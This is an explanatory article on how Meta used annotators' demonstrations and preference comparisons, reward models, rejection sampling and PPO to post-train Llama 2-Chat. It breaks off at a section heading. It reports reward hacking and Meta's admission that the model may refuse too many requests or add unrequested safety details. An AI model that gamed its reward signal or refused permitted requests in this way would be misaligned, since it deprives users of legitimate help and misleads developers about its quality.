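# Human demonstrations and annotations in the training of Llama and Gemini

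## What kinds of human data turn a language model into an assistant?

Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini are families of large language models, and both are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of general text. All later training is called post-training. During this stage, paid people write prompts and answers, and judge answers that a model has written. Meta has published many figures about this work, but Google has published few.

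Pretraining teaches a model one task, which is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. Each wrong prediction leads to a small correction in the model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that its model was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. A model that predicts so much text well has picked up grammar, many facts and how explanations are usually structured. But the task doesn't require the model to answer questions. On the web, a question often appears in a list of other questions, and then the best prediction is another question.

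OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares how two models responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, a pretrained model, produced more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after post-training, started to explain that people went to the moon. Thomas Scialom, who worked on the post-training of Llama 2 and Llama 3 at Meta, similarly said on the Latent Space podcast that without some training on instructions, a model just goes on finishing sentences.

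Most of an assistant's knowledge seems to be in the language model before anyone writes a demonstration. OpenAI wrote that post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and argued that it could hardly have taught many new ones, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This argument is inferred from the amounts of compute and data and concerns one model from 2022, but it helps explain how a modest amount of human work can change a model's behaviour so much.

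### What people supply

The people who do this work are called annotators, though Google's documents often call them raters. A developer usually finds them through a vendor, an outside company that recruits and manages them. An invented prompt illustrates what they supply: "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?"

Either an annotator or an ordinary user has to write that prompt. When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, it had few suitable prompts from users, because people seldom sent plain instructions to a model that did not follow them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues therefore had annotators write the first ones (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Developers usually leave the prompt out of the text that the model must predict, so that the model learns "how to respond, not how to ask", as Nathan Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training.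 Prompts still matter because they determine what the model practises, so if no one asks about food, the model gets no practice in answering questions about it.

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer to imitate, and a human demonstration is one whose answer a person wrote. For the bread prompt, an annotator might write that cold makes the starch in bread firm up sooner, and that it is better to freeze what won't be eaten in a day or two. From this the model can learn a fact about starch, but also that a question calls for an answer, that two sentences are enough for this one, and that a practical tip is welcome. Demonstrations can also teach refusal. In one that Touvron and colleagues print, a user asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast, and the annotator politely declines.

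In a preference comparison, the model produces two answers and the annotator records which is better, and often by how much. Suppose one answer wrongly claims that bread goes stale in the fridge because dry air pulls the water out of it. The other correctly explains the role of starch but takes four paragraphs. The annotator picks the long one and marks it "slightly better", one of the four grades Meta used for Llama 2. Apart from the prompt, the record contains no human-written text, and it includes no reason for the choice. It takes many comparisons to tell whether the annotator cared about correctness or simply likes long answers.

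Scialom told Latent Space that when Llama 3 annotators faced two very bad answers, for instance in code, they would edit the better one until it was correct. In the bread example, an annotator could cut the four paragraphs down to two sentences. The edited answer is a demonstration for the model to imitate, and it can also be used in a comparison, since it is better than the answer it replaced.

### Why comparing costs less than writing

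An annotator writing the bread answer has to know or look up the reason, put it into words and check it, while an annotator comparing two answers reads them and chooses one. Scialom gave haikus as an example, saying that he is terrible at writing one about language models but can tell which of two he prefers. He also said that preference data costs less than written answers and is much easier to collect at scale.

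Touvron and colleagues also argued that even good annotators vary widely in how they write, and that a model trained on their answers learns to reproduce the careless ones too. The model also cannot be expected to write better than the best annotator. Comparisons loosen that limit, because people can judge which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. For Llama 2, Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and more than 1.4 million comparisons.

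The argument is plausible but has weaknesses. Touvron and colleagues say only that people are "arguably" more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them. Comparisons are also noisy. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. And a haiku is an easy example, because judging one takes only taste. An annotator who does not know why bread goes stale may well prefer the incorrect explanation about dry air, which is shorter and sounds right.

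### How training uses the human data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to use human data. Developers train the model to reproduce given answers to prompts, one token at a time, much as in pretraining, except that only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. The training is called SFT whether people wrote the answers, a model generated them, or the dataset mixes both.

Comparisons contain no text to copy, so developers usually use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers commonly build it from the language model, replacing the last part so that it outputs a score instead of the next token. Training then pushes the score of each preferred answer above the score of the rejected one. A single comparison makes almost no difference, but after many thousands of them on all sorts of prompts, the reward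 model can score an answer that no annotator has ever read.

That score predicts what annotators would prefer, not whether an answer is true. If annotators often fell for the dry-air story, it will score well. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well such predictions carry over to other people. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators they had been trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out annotators 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but all the annotators had been hired through the same process. The researchers also warn that the method fits a model to a specific group of people, mostly OpenAI's annotators and researchers, rather than to "human values" at large.

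Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model. In its classic form, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This repeats over many prompts without a person reading the answers. The language model can drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model and score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. To limit the drift, OpenAI added a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by SFT.

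OpenAI researchers used the three-stage recipe of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning to train models to summarise text, then extended it to general assistants with InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts and ranked four to nine model answers for each of 33,207 prompts. The rankings produced roughly ten times as many pairwise comparisons as prompts. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

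Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. The language model generates several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the language model on the highest-scoring one. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 answers per prompt, or more. Suppose the model writes ten answers to the bread prompt. Three give dry air as the cause, several ramble, and one explains the starch in two sentences and gets the top score. That answer is added to the next batch of SFT data and used in the same way as the annotator's demonstration. Touvron and colleagues count rejection sampling as a form of RLHF, while Lambert calls it "just filtered supervised learning". Both descriptions are fair, since the answers are chosen based on human preferences and then used for ordinary SFT.

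Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2023), does not need a separate reward model. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that RLHF uses preference data to train a reward model, which then helps train the language model, whereas DPO uses the data to train the language model directly. With the two bread answers, DPO would widen the gap between the probability of the starch explanation and that of the dry-air story. The procedure is lighter than RLHF and needs no reinforcement learning. The trained model can also stand in for a reward model, by comparing the probability it gives a new answer with the probability its starting model gives the same answer. The 2023 paper left open how well DPO handles unfamiliar prompts compared with an explicit reward model.

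The winning bread answer from rejection sampling is already synthetic data, meaning training examples whose prompts, answers or labels come from a model. Developers can also have a model write the prompts. In the procedure Lambert describes, they start with good prompts, often written by people, ask a strong model to alter them, and have the same or another model answer the new versions. The bread prompt might become questions about cake, tortillas or cooked rice. This easily produces ten times as much data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the next generation of Llama, gives three reasons for using synthetic data for code: it costs less than intensive annotation, comes in larger amounts and does not depend on the annotators' expertise.

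For some tasks, an automatic check can replace human judgment. A unit test, a small program that runs a piece of code and checks the result, can show whether the code does what it should, and a known solution can show whether a sum is right. Training signals from such checks are called verifiable rewards. There is no such test for the quality of an explanation, such as one of why bread goes stale.

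Developers usually repeat these steps in rounds. In each round they collect human data, train the model, and use the improved model to produce data for the next round. The human seed is everything that people contribute to this process (prompts, demonstrations, edits and comparisons) from which later training data are developed.

### Prompt, answer and judgement

After a few rounds of training, "human data" becomes hard to define. A person may have supplied the prompt, the answer or the judgement of which answer is better, and the combination varies with the kind of training example.

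| Example | Prompt from | Answer from | Judgement from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | a person | a person | no comparison needed |
| Preference comparison | a person | a model, twice | a person |
| Edited answer | a person | a model, then a person | a person |
| Answer kept by rejection sampling | a person | a model | a reward model that learned from people |
| Answer to a model-written variant | a model | a model | a reward model, another model or an automatic check |

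The table covers cases where a person typed the original prompt, as in the bread example, but that person need not be an annotator. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 training prompts, all from OpenAI's customers, and no annotator had answered them or ranked responses to them. Ouyang and colleagues correctly describe this dataset as having no human labels, but people wrote every prompt in it.

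The same ambiguity affects published breakdowns of training data. For languages other than English, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists "human annotations" and "rejection sampled data" as separate shares, yet Meta generated the rejection-sampled share from prompts that came from human annotation. A reader who wants to know how much people wrote has to decide whether to count those prompts. People's judgements are even harder to find in such a breakdown, because a reward model trained on their comparisons can score any number of new answers, and the breakdown counts each answer it selects as model-generated.

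## What did people write and judge for Llama 2?

When Meta began work on Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2 that it released in July 2023, many people on the team preferred demonstrations to comparisons because a model can learn from every word of a written answer, while a comparison records only one choice. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train on comparisons, also had a reputation for instability. Touvron and colleagues report that the team came to favor comparisons during the project.

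### What annotators wrote

Meta's team began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data that other researchers had published. Third parties offered millions more examples, but many lacked variety and quality, especially for teaching a model to hold a conversation. So the team set them aside and had vendors collect several thousand better examples. Touvron and colleagues write that results "notably improved" but give no figures, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from better writing and how much from prompts that looked more like conversation.

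"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" includes two of the new demonstrations. In the helpfulness example, the annotator asks for a poem to help them remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with a line for each, then writes it in rhyming couplets that link helium to balloons, lithium to batteries and fluorine to teeth. The safety example is a request for a brutal roast. The answer refuses, explains the objection to vulgar and hurtful language, offers constructive feedback instead, and mentions that there are other ways to be funny.

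In both cases the same annotator wrote the prompt and the answer. Meta used no data from its own users, so these prompts reflect what annotators thought to ask. By contrast, OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts that its customers had typed.

Meta asked annotators for answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. When a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, harmlessness took priority over being informative or helpful. The guidelines ruled out text that promoted crime, encouraged dangerous behaviour, abused anyone or was sexually explicit.

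A separate set of 1,000 examples dealt with time. One question was how long ago Barack Obama became president, which has a different answer each year. Each example came with the date of the question and the date before which the question would make no sense. After training on this set, the model seemed able to organise its knowledge by date. The team checked this only informally, by trying dozens of questions by hand, but the result fits the idea that a few demonstrations can bring out knowledge a model already has.

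The team also found that a model's performance could differ markedly depending on which vendor and annotation platform its data came from, so the number of demonstrations is a poor guide to their value.

### How Meta chose annotators and checked their work

Candidates had to pass four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and only those who scored 90% on its opening part could continue. The second had 42 questions, which covered sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers. To pass it, candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score four out of five on the written ones.

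For the third test, members of Meta's team first graded and ranked a set of answers. Candidates passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26 of 31 questions. Finally, candidates wrote answers to at least six of 18 prompts, and Meta assessed each answer by hand to see whether it was good enough to use.

Meta's tests selected annotators for skill and for agreement with the team's judgments. A good writer who ranked answers differently from the team would have failed. The preferences annotators later recorded therefore partly reflected the team's own, much as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged for InstructGPT.

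Content managers then reviewed the annotations and approved the ones Meta would use. An acceptable answer had to fit the earlier conversation, follow the prompt's instructions, be free of writing errors and avoid the forbidden categories. Reviewers could make small changes themselves before approving an answer, so some "handwritten" answers had two authors. They rejected answers that needed large changes and explained how to improve them. The four listed criteria do not include factual accuracy, although the annotators' instructions asked for truthful answers.

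Nathan Lambert wrote in July 2023 that the Llama 2 report seemed to be missing an account of how Meta had filtered its data to find the strong examples. The review process is part of the explanation, but it doesn't show how the team came to prefer one vendor's data to another's, which may have mattered more.

### Why the team stopped at 27,540 demonstrations

Touvron and colleagues report that tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough for a high-quality result. They changed their priorities after carefully comparing human answers with the SFT model's answers on 180 examples. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive with the handwritten ones, which suggested that annotators could spend more of their time comparing answers.

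The main weakness of this check is that Touvron and colleagues give no score, so "often" might mean a third of the time or nearly always. They also don't explain how they chose the 180 examples or whether the readers knew which answers came from people. It also matters whether the model had trained on the same prompts. If it had, it had already seen the annotators' answers twice, since SFT made two passes through the data. The small sample is less of a problem. If it was random and the model had matched the annotator in half of the examples, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, which is good enough for deciding how to spend an annotation budget.

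The check probably reveals little about programming or mathematics, since matching an annotator's household advice is much easier than matching a programmer's code. In an episode of the Super Data Science Podcast, *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), Thomas Scialom said that the team had rushed from the first Llama to the second and had focused mainly on natural language, not code. He agreed that Llama 2 was not that good at code or mathematics.

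The check makes it plausible that, for ordinary conversation, more handwritten answers of the same kind would have added little. It does not show that the demonstrations were unnecessary, because the model being compared with the annotators had learned from their answers.

For safety, the team reached this point after only a few thousand demonstrations. Annotators first wrote prompts meant to provoke an unsafe answer. Meta's instructions grouped these prompts by topic (crime, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine or law) and by technique, such as role play, false premises, metaphor or deliberate misspelling. The annotators then wrote the answer the model should have given, which was supposed to address any immediate danger first, explain the risks, and add further information if possible.

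The model learned this pattern quickly, and its safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. The team then switched entirely to comparisons for safety. However, Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that users may find the finished model declines too many requests or adds too many safety details.

Besides the annotators, more than 350 people took part in red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. They included Meta employees, contract workers and people from outside vendors, and some were specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law or creative writing. They talked with the model and rated how risky each conversation was. Meta used some of this material for fine-tuning and for training on feedback.

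### How a comparison worked

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, often as part of a longer conversation, and two variants of the model answered it. The team also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, to make the two answers differ more.

Annotators had to pick the better of two answers, then grade the difference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta had them compare two answers, rather than rank several at once as OpenAI's annotators had for InstructGPT, mainly because this brought in the widest variety of prompts.

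Annotators judged helpfulness and safety under separate instructions, because the two can conflict. Detailed directions for making a bomb, for example, can be helpful but are not safe. In the safety comparisons, the annotator wrote a prompt designed to provoke the model, chose the safer answer, and labelled which answers were safe. In 18% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer was safe and the other was not. Both answers were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%, so most pairs required a finer distinction than safe or unsafe. The team left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed that people would also prefer the safer answer.

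The team received the comparisons in weekly batches. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, and each improvement to Llama 2-Chat changed the answers it produced. The team therefore collected comparisons of answers from the latest versions before each new round of tuning. Comparing an answer from the previous model with one from the new model also let the team check, without extra annotation, that the new model had not become worse.

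Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a similar weekly schedule in ordinary vendor contracts. A typical contract might run for six weeks, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Meta collected 14 batches, which quickly increased in size.

| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per answer | Average tokens per example, including earlier conversation |
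|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 | 547 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 183 | 653 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 210 | 662 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 | 1,008 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 234 | 799 |

The last batch was about 45 times as large as the first, and the last three batches made up 45% of the total. Touvron and colleagues explain that the batches grew because Meta kept adding annotators, who worked faster as they got used to the task. The examples also grew longer, partly because the team deliberately collected more multi-turn conversations.

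The work also became harder. Annotators started with fairly simple prompts and gradually moved on to complex ones that would teach the model new skills. As the model improved, its two answers differed less. The share of pairs marked "negligibly better/unsure" rose dramatically over the batches, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Meta collected most of its comparisons when they were typically hardest to make, so a great many of the 1.4 million judgements were close to a toss-up.

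Meta's comparisons made up only about half of the data for training its reward models. The rest came from public datasets, including preference data from Anthropic and OpenAI and about a million comparisons from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Meta needed these datasets at first because it had no data of its own. It kept them later because it saw no harm from them and hoped they would help the reward models generalize to unfamiliar answers and make reward hacking less likely. Some of the judgements behind Llama 2 therefore came from people who had never worked for Meta or seen its guidelines.

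### From a choice to a score

The team trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because a single score would have had to blend the two judgements, which can differ sharply for the same answer. In the report, an answer explaining how a Ponzi scheme works and how its organisers set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness but 0.21 for safety. Another answer, which refused to help someone cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

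During training, each pair of answers earns the reward model a penalty, called the loss. If *c* is the score of the chosen answer and *r* the score of the rejected one, the loss is:

loss = −ln σ(*c* − *r* − *m*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Without the margin *m*, σ(*c* − *r*) can be read as the model's estimate of the probability that the annotator would choose the answer scored *c*. The loss is small when that estimate is close to 1 and grows as the estimate falls. The margin is larger when the annotator saw a bigger difference between the answers, so the scores must be further apart to keep the loss small. In one version that Meta tried, *m* was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better/unsure".

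Suppose the annotator chose the starch explanation of stale bread over the dry-air one, and the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, a difference of 0.8. If the annotator marked the starch explanation "negligibly better", the margin is 0, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If they marked it "significantly better", the margin is 1, so the number inside the function becomes −0.2, σ(−0.2) is 0.45, and the loss rises to 0.80. The model ranks the answers correctly in both cases, but in the second the difference between its scores is smaller than the margin, and training pushes the scores apart almost twice as hard.

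The margin made little difference. On Meta's helpfulness test, average accuracy rose from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with the one above. For pairs marked "significantly better", it rose from 79.1% to 80.4%. A second version tripled every margin. This raised accuracy on those pairs to 80.7% but slightly lowered it on the closest pairs. Lambert thought the idea was logical as long as annotators' grades were not too noisy. The small gain suggests that the grade added only a little usable information beyond the choice itself.

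The safety labels helped more. Adding a term to the loss that trained the safety reward model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones raised the share of unsafe answers it caught at a fixed threshold from 73.0% to 90.4%. Its accuracy in predicting annotators' choices rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%.

### How well the reward models predicted people's choices

The team held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test the reward model. The model scored both answers in each pair and was counted correct if it gave the annotator's choice the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance.

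| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model on helpfulness test | Safety model on safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy on helpfulness was only 63.2%, close to the figure for "slightly better" pairs, so the test must have contained many close calls. No model can reliably predict a choice that another annotator might have made differently. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers, where the reward models did much better, matters most for improving the chat model. The team also asked GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, which answer was best, and it chose the annotators' preferred answer in only 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs. GPT-4 had never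 trained on Meta's comparisons, so this result reflects how specific these preferences were more than which model was the better judge.

Larger reward models were more accurate, as were those trained on more comparisons, and accuracy was still improving when the team had used all its data. By contrast, the team had stopped collecting demonstrations because it thought it had enough. Touvron and colleagues also claim that a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better Llama 2-Chat, other things being equal. This holds only if annotators prefer the answers that are in fact better.

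### Are people better at judging than at writing?

Meta argues for comparisons on the grounds that annotators' written answers vary in quality and limit how well a model trained on them can write. When annotators compare answers instead, the reward model learns to give careless answers low scores, and the chat model produces fewer of them. Comparisons can also reward the chat model for an answer that no annotator would have written. Touvron and colleagues conclude that the superior writing abilities of language models are "fundamentally driven by RLHF", and that supervised data may no longer be the gold standard.

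Lambert called the Llama 2 paper the first to argue that RLHF raises the limit on what a model can do. In 2023, other groups tended to present RLHF as a tool for style or safety. In his textbook, Lambert accepts that judging answers is easier than writing them, for AI models as well as people, but he points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one shown, and sometimes both are wrong.

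Meta had three people independently compare answers from finished models for helpfulness on a seven-point scale. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a statistic where 0 means that people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 means that they always agree. AC2 gives partial credit for near misses, such as "better" against "slightly better". Agreement was lower when the models were similar, as with the largest Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, and higher when there was a clear winner.

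Raters agreed much more about safety, with scores between 0.70 and 0.95, perhaps partly because most answers were plainly safe. They agreed less about models that often broke the safety rules, which gave them more difficult cases to decide.

These numbers come from evaluations of finished models, not from the comparisons used to train Llama 2. For the training comparisons, Touvron and colleagues say only that annotators agreed more often when the answers were clearly different. They give no comparable measure of how much annotators' writing varied. It is therefore still a reasonable guess that people judge more consistently than they write, but agreement of 0.37 to 0.55 does not strongly support it.

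Comparisons may still be a better choice than demonstrations even if annotators are inconsistent. If their mistakes are random, many will cancel out over a million comparisons, and the reward model can still learn what people usually prefer. A careless demonstration, however, becomes an answer that the language model is trained to imitate. This seems to be a better argument for Meta's choice than consistency, but it fails when many annotators make the same mistake.

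Meta's team found that when Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT both answered a factual question correctly, raters sometimes preferred Llama 2-Chat for its style. Lambert lists other common biases in preference data, such as favoring long answers, certain formatting and flattery. A larger dataset does not remove these biases, and a reward model trained on it may learn them more precisely.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on assessing and motivating annotators, argues that tired or inexpert people commonly give poor preference labels even when they mean well. If nobody monitors their work, they tend to save effort by choosing at random. Such labels are hard to find in a large dataset because a careless choice looks the same as a considered one. Meta's reviewers could correct spelling or reject an answer that ignored its prompt, but these checks work much better on written text than on a choice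 between two answers.

The evidence that comparisons improved Llama 2 is stronger than the evidence about why. Touvron and colleagues show that successive versions scored higher and gave fewer very bad answers. By itself, this evidence is partly circular, because the scores came from a reward model and training aimed to raise them. But the team also used GPT-4, which had no such role in training, to compare the latest version with ChatGPT. GPT-4 chose Llama 2-Chat more than 60% of the time, a smaller lead than Meta's reward models gave it.

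For Llama 3, Meta kept this division of labour, in which models do more of the writing and people do more of the judging. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that models wrote many of the answers used for supervised fine-tuning.

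## How did Llama 2 turn human judgements into new training answers?

Meta trained reward models on annotators' preference comparisons, then used those models to select new training answers, mainly through rejection sampling. An annotator's choice between two answers could therefore influence the answers to prompts the annotator never saw.

### The procedure step by step

Touvron and colleagues ran rejection sampling only on the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. One round worked like this:

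1. Take a prompt that a person wrote. Each new batch of comparisons supplied more of them, and the team also reused the prompts that annotators had written to provoke unsafe answers.
2. Draw K answers to it from the latest version of the model.
3. Score each answer with the best reward model available at the time.
4. Keep the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.
5. After doing this for every prompt, fine-tune the model on the kept answers, much as in SFT.

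The kept answer became the "new gold standard" for its prompt, a role that a handwritten demonstration had played in the first stage of training. A developer can also stop after the fourth step and show the winning answer to the user. This is called best-of-K (or best-of-N) sampling, and it leaves the model unchanged, so the developer has to generate K answers to every question. Meta instead generated them during training, hoping that the model would then produce similar answers on the first attempt.

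Meta kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Lambert contrasts this with keeping the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. In his example, with five prompts and four answers to each, the second method keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another. That method can favour easy prompts, where scores tend to be high. Meta's method keeps hard prompts in the training data, but if all K answers to a prompt are wrong, one of them still becomes a training example.

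Touvron and colleagues plot results for up to 100 answers per prompt but don't give the number (K) they used in training. The amount of data this stage involved can be roughly judged from a safety experiment, in which they fine-tuned the pretrained model on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and up to 100,000 safety examples. They don't say who or what wrote these answers, but Meta had collected only 27,540 demonstrations, about one for every 36 examples in the full mix, so models presumably wrote most of the rest.

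### Why each extra answer adds less

If the scores of a model's answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a single answer will score at the mean on average, and the best of several will score higher. The table shows how much higher in standard deviations, a measure of the scores' spread. It also gives upper limits on two other quantities, explained below.

| Answers drawn (K) | Average best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Limit on divergence from the original model | Limit on win rate against a single answer |
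|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.43 | 96.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 99.0% |

Going from 10 answers to 30 raises the best answer's score by half a standard deviation. Going from 30 to 100 raises it slightly less, despite adding 70 answers instead of 20. An extra answer helps only if it is better than all the others, and the chance of that falls from 1 in 11 for the eleventh answer to 1 in 101 for the 101st. When a late answer is the best so far, it is usually only slightly better, because the previous best already scored so high that few answers score much higher.

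Meta's curves have the same general shape. For each K from 1 to 100, the team averaged the maximum and the median reward over its training prompts. The maximum rose with K, while the median stayed flat. Touvron and colleagues call the gap between the two the potential gain from rejection sampling. The gain is only potential because a model fine-tuned on the best answers won't produce an equally good one every time. The normal distribution is also only an approximation here, because Meta's reward scores run from 0 to 1. If a typical answer already scores 0.95, even a hundred attempts can't improve on it much.

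The third column of the table shows how far selection can move the answers away from what the model would normally write. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected answer, one takes the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made it, then averages over the selected answers. A divergence of 0 means that selection has changed nothing. For best-of-K, researchers have often used this formula:

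divergence = ln K − (K − 1)/K

The formula follows from ranking the answers. Let *u* be the share of the model's answers that a given answer beats. For a single draw, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of K draws, its probability density is K*u*^(K−1), which is concentrated near 1. The logarithm of that density is ln K + (K − 1) ln *u*. The average of ln *u* over the selected answers is −1/K, so the average log density is ln K − (K − 1)/K.

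However, this derivation assumes that the model almost never writes the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper limit and that the true divergence can be far lower. For example, a model might have only two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Selection can at most double the probability of the good answer, however many samples are drawn, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 3.62 for K = 100 and keeps growing with K. In tests on Gemma, one of Google's openly released models, the formula already greatly overestimated the divergence at about 20 answers for questions such as "What is the capital of France?"

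The same researchers proved that the best of K answers beats a single fresh answer at most K/(K + 1) of the time, as judged by the reward model. If K + 1 answers are drawn and one is set aside as the opponent, each is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins once in K + 1 times. With 10 answers the limit is 90.9%, so drawing another 90 can add little.

This depends on the answers differing from one another. Raising the temperature makes them more varied, but Touvron and colleagues found that the best temperature changed during training, so they had to keep readjusting it. For a version that had been through RLHF, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 answers. Lambert recommends a lower range, 0.7 to 1.0, as a general rule.

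RLHF also changed how much temperature affected answers to different kinds of prompts. The team drew 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts at a range of temperatures. After RLHF, a higher temperature still produced varied poems, but the answers to factual questions became increasingly alike. This is desirable if the repeated answer is correct, but rejection sampling can't do much if it is wrong, because there may be no correct answer among the K samples.

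### From RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5

The team trained five successive versions with human feedback, which it named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4 it used only rejection sampling.

Each version needed fresh comparisons because selection magnifies the reward model's mistakes. An answer can get the top score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and searching through many answers turns up both kinds. As an invented example, suppose that scores and people's real preferences are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.6. The top-scoring of 30 answers then scores 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, but people would rate it only 1.2 above. Now suppose that the model changes, so that its answers differ from those the reward model was trained on, and the correlation falls to 0.3. The top answer still scores 2.0 above the mean, but the real gain has halved to 0.6. The scores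 alone would not reveal the problem, but new comparisons of the latest version's answers could both reveal and correct it.

Meta's team also had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward scores broadly matched their ratings. The team then scored answers with a separate reward model, trained on a range of public preference datasets, to check whether Llama 2-Chat was improving only by the standards of Meta's own reward models. They saw no sign of this and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it.

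Despite these checks, V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, which the team noticed by reading the model's output. Through V3, the team had trained each version only on answers selected from the previous one, so V3 learned only from V2's answers. The average scores did not show the decline in rhyming, because overall quality kept improving. V3 was also the first version of Llama 2-Chat to score higher than ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety, according to Meta's reward models.

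Touvron and colleagues do not establish why V3 got worse at rhyming, though they point to research on forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. Their training procedure suggests a possible explanation. They mention that each new version started again from the base model, so skills an earlier version had learned in post-training could be passed on only through the new training answers. If V2 rhymed a little less reliably than V1, or if the reward model gave little weight to rhyme, V3 would have had fewer good rhymes to imitate. A process like this does not restore a skill once it has disappeared from the selected answers.

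For later versions, the team therefore added the best answers from all earlier versions, including those used for V1 and V2. Touvron and colleagues report that this brought considerable improvements and dealt with the problem. The fix is sensible, since good rhymes from V1 would be available again. But they give no figures, so readers cannot tell how much rhyming ability V3 had lost, how fully later versions recovered it, or whether other skills had declined unnoticed.

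After V4, the team added a second method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The team first trained a version with rejection sampling, then applied PPO to it before drawing the next set of answers. In rejection sampling, one fixed version of the model writes many answers to each prompt. In PPO, the model writes one answer per prompt, and training adjusts it slightly according to the score before it writes the next one. Touvron and colleagues note that the difference was smaller in practice, because repeated rounds of rejection sampling also updated the model between rounds.

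PPO aimed to maximize this quantity:

reward = score − β × divergence from the starting model

The penalty is there to limit reward hacking. Its weight, β, was 0.01 for the two smallest models and 0.005 for the two largest.

The score came from the safety reward model if the team had tagged the prompt as risky or if that model gave the answer less than 0.15. Otherwise, it came from the helpfulness reward model. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The tags therefore mattered, because an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt had a fair chance of being rewarded for helpfulness.

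PPO ran for 200 to 400 steps of 512 answers each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers per run. A reward model scored the answers, so no one had to read them. Each step took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a run lasted between 18 and 37 hours.

Lambert is puzzled that no one has fully reproduced rejection sampling publicly. He suspects that training a good reward model involves some subtle tricks. Meta released the finished Llama 2-Chat models, but other researchers would also need its comparisons and reward models to test claims such as the one about rhyming.

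### How the largest model taught the smaller ones

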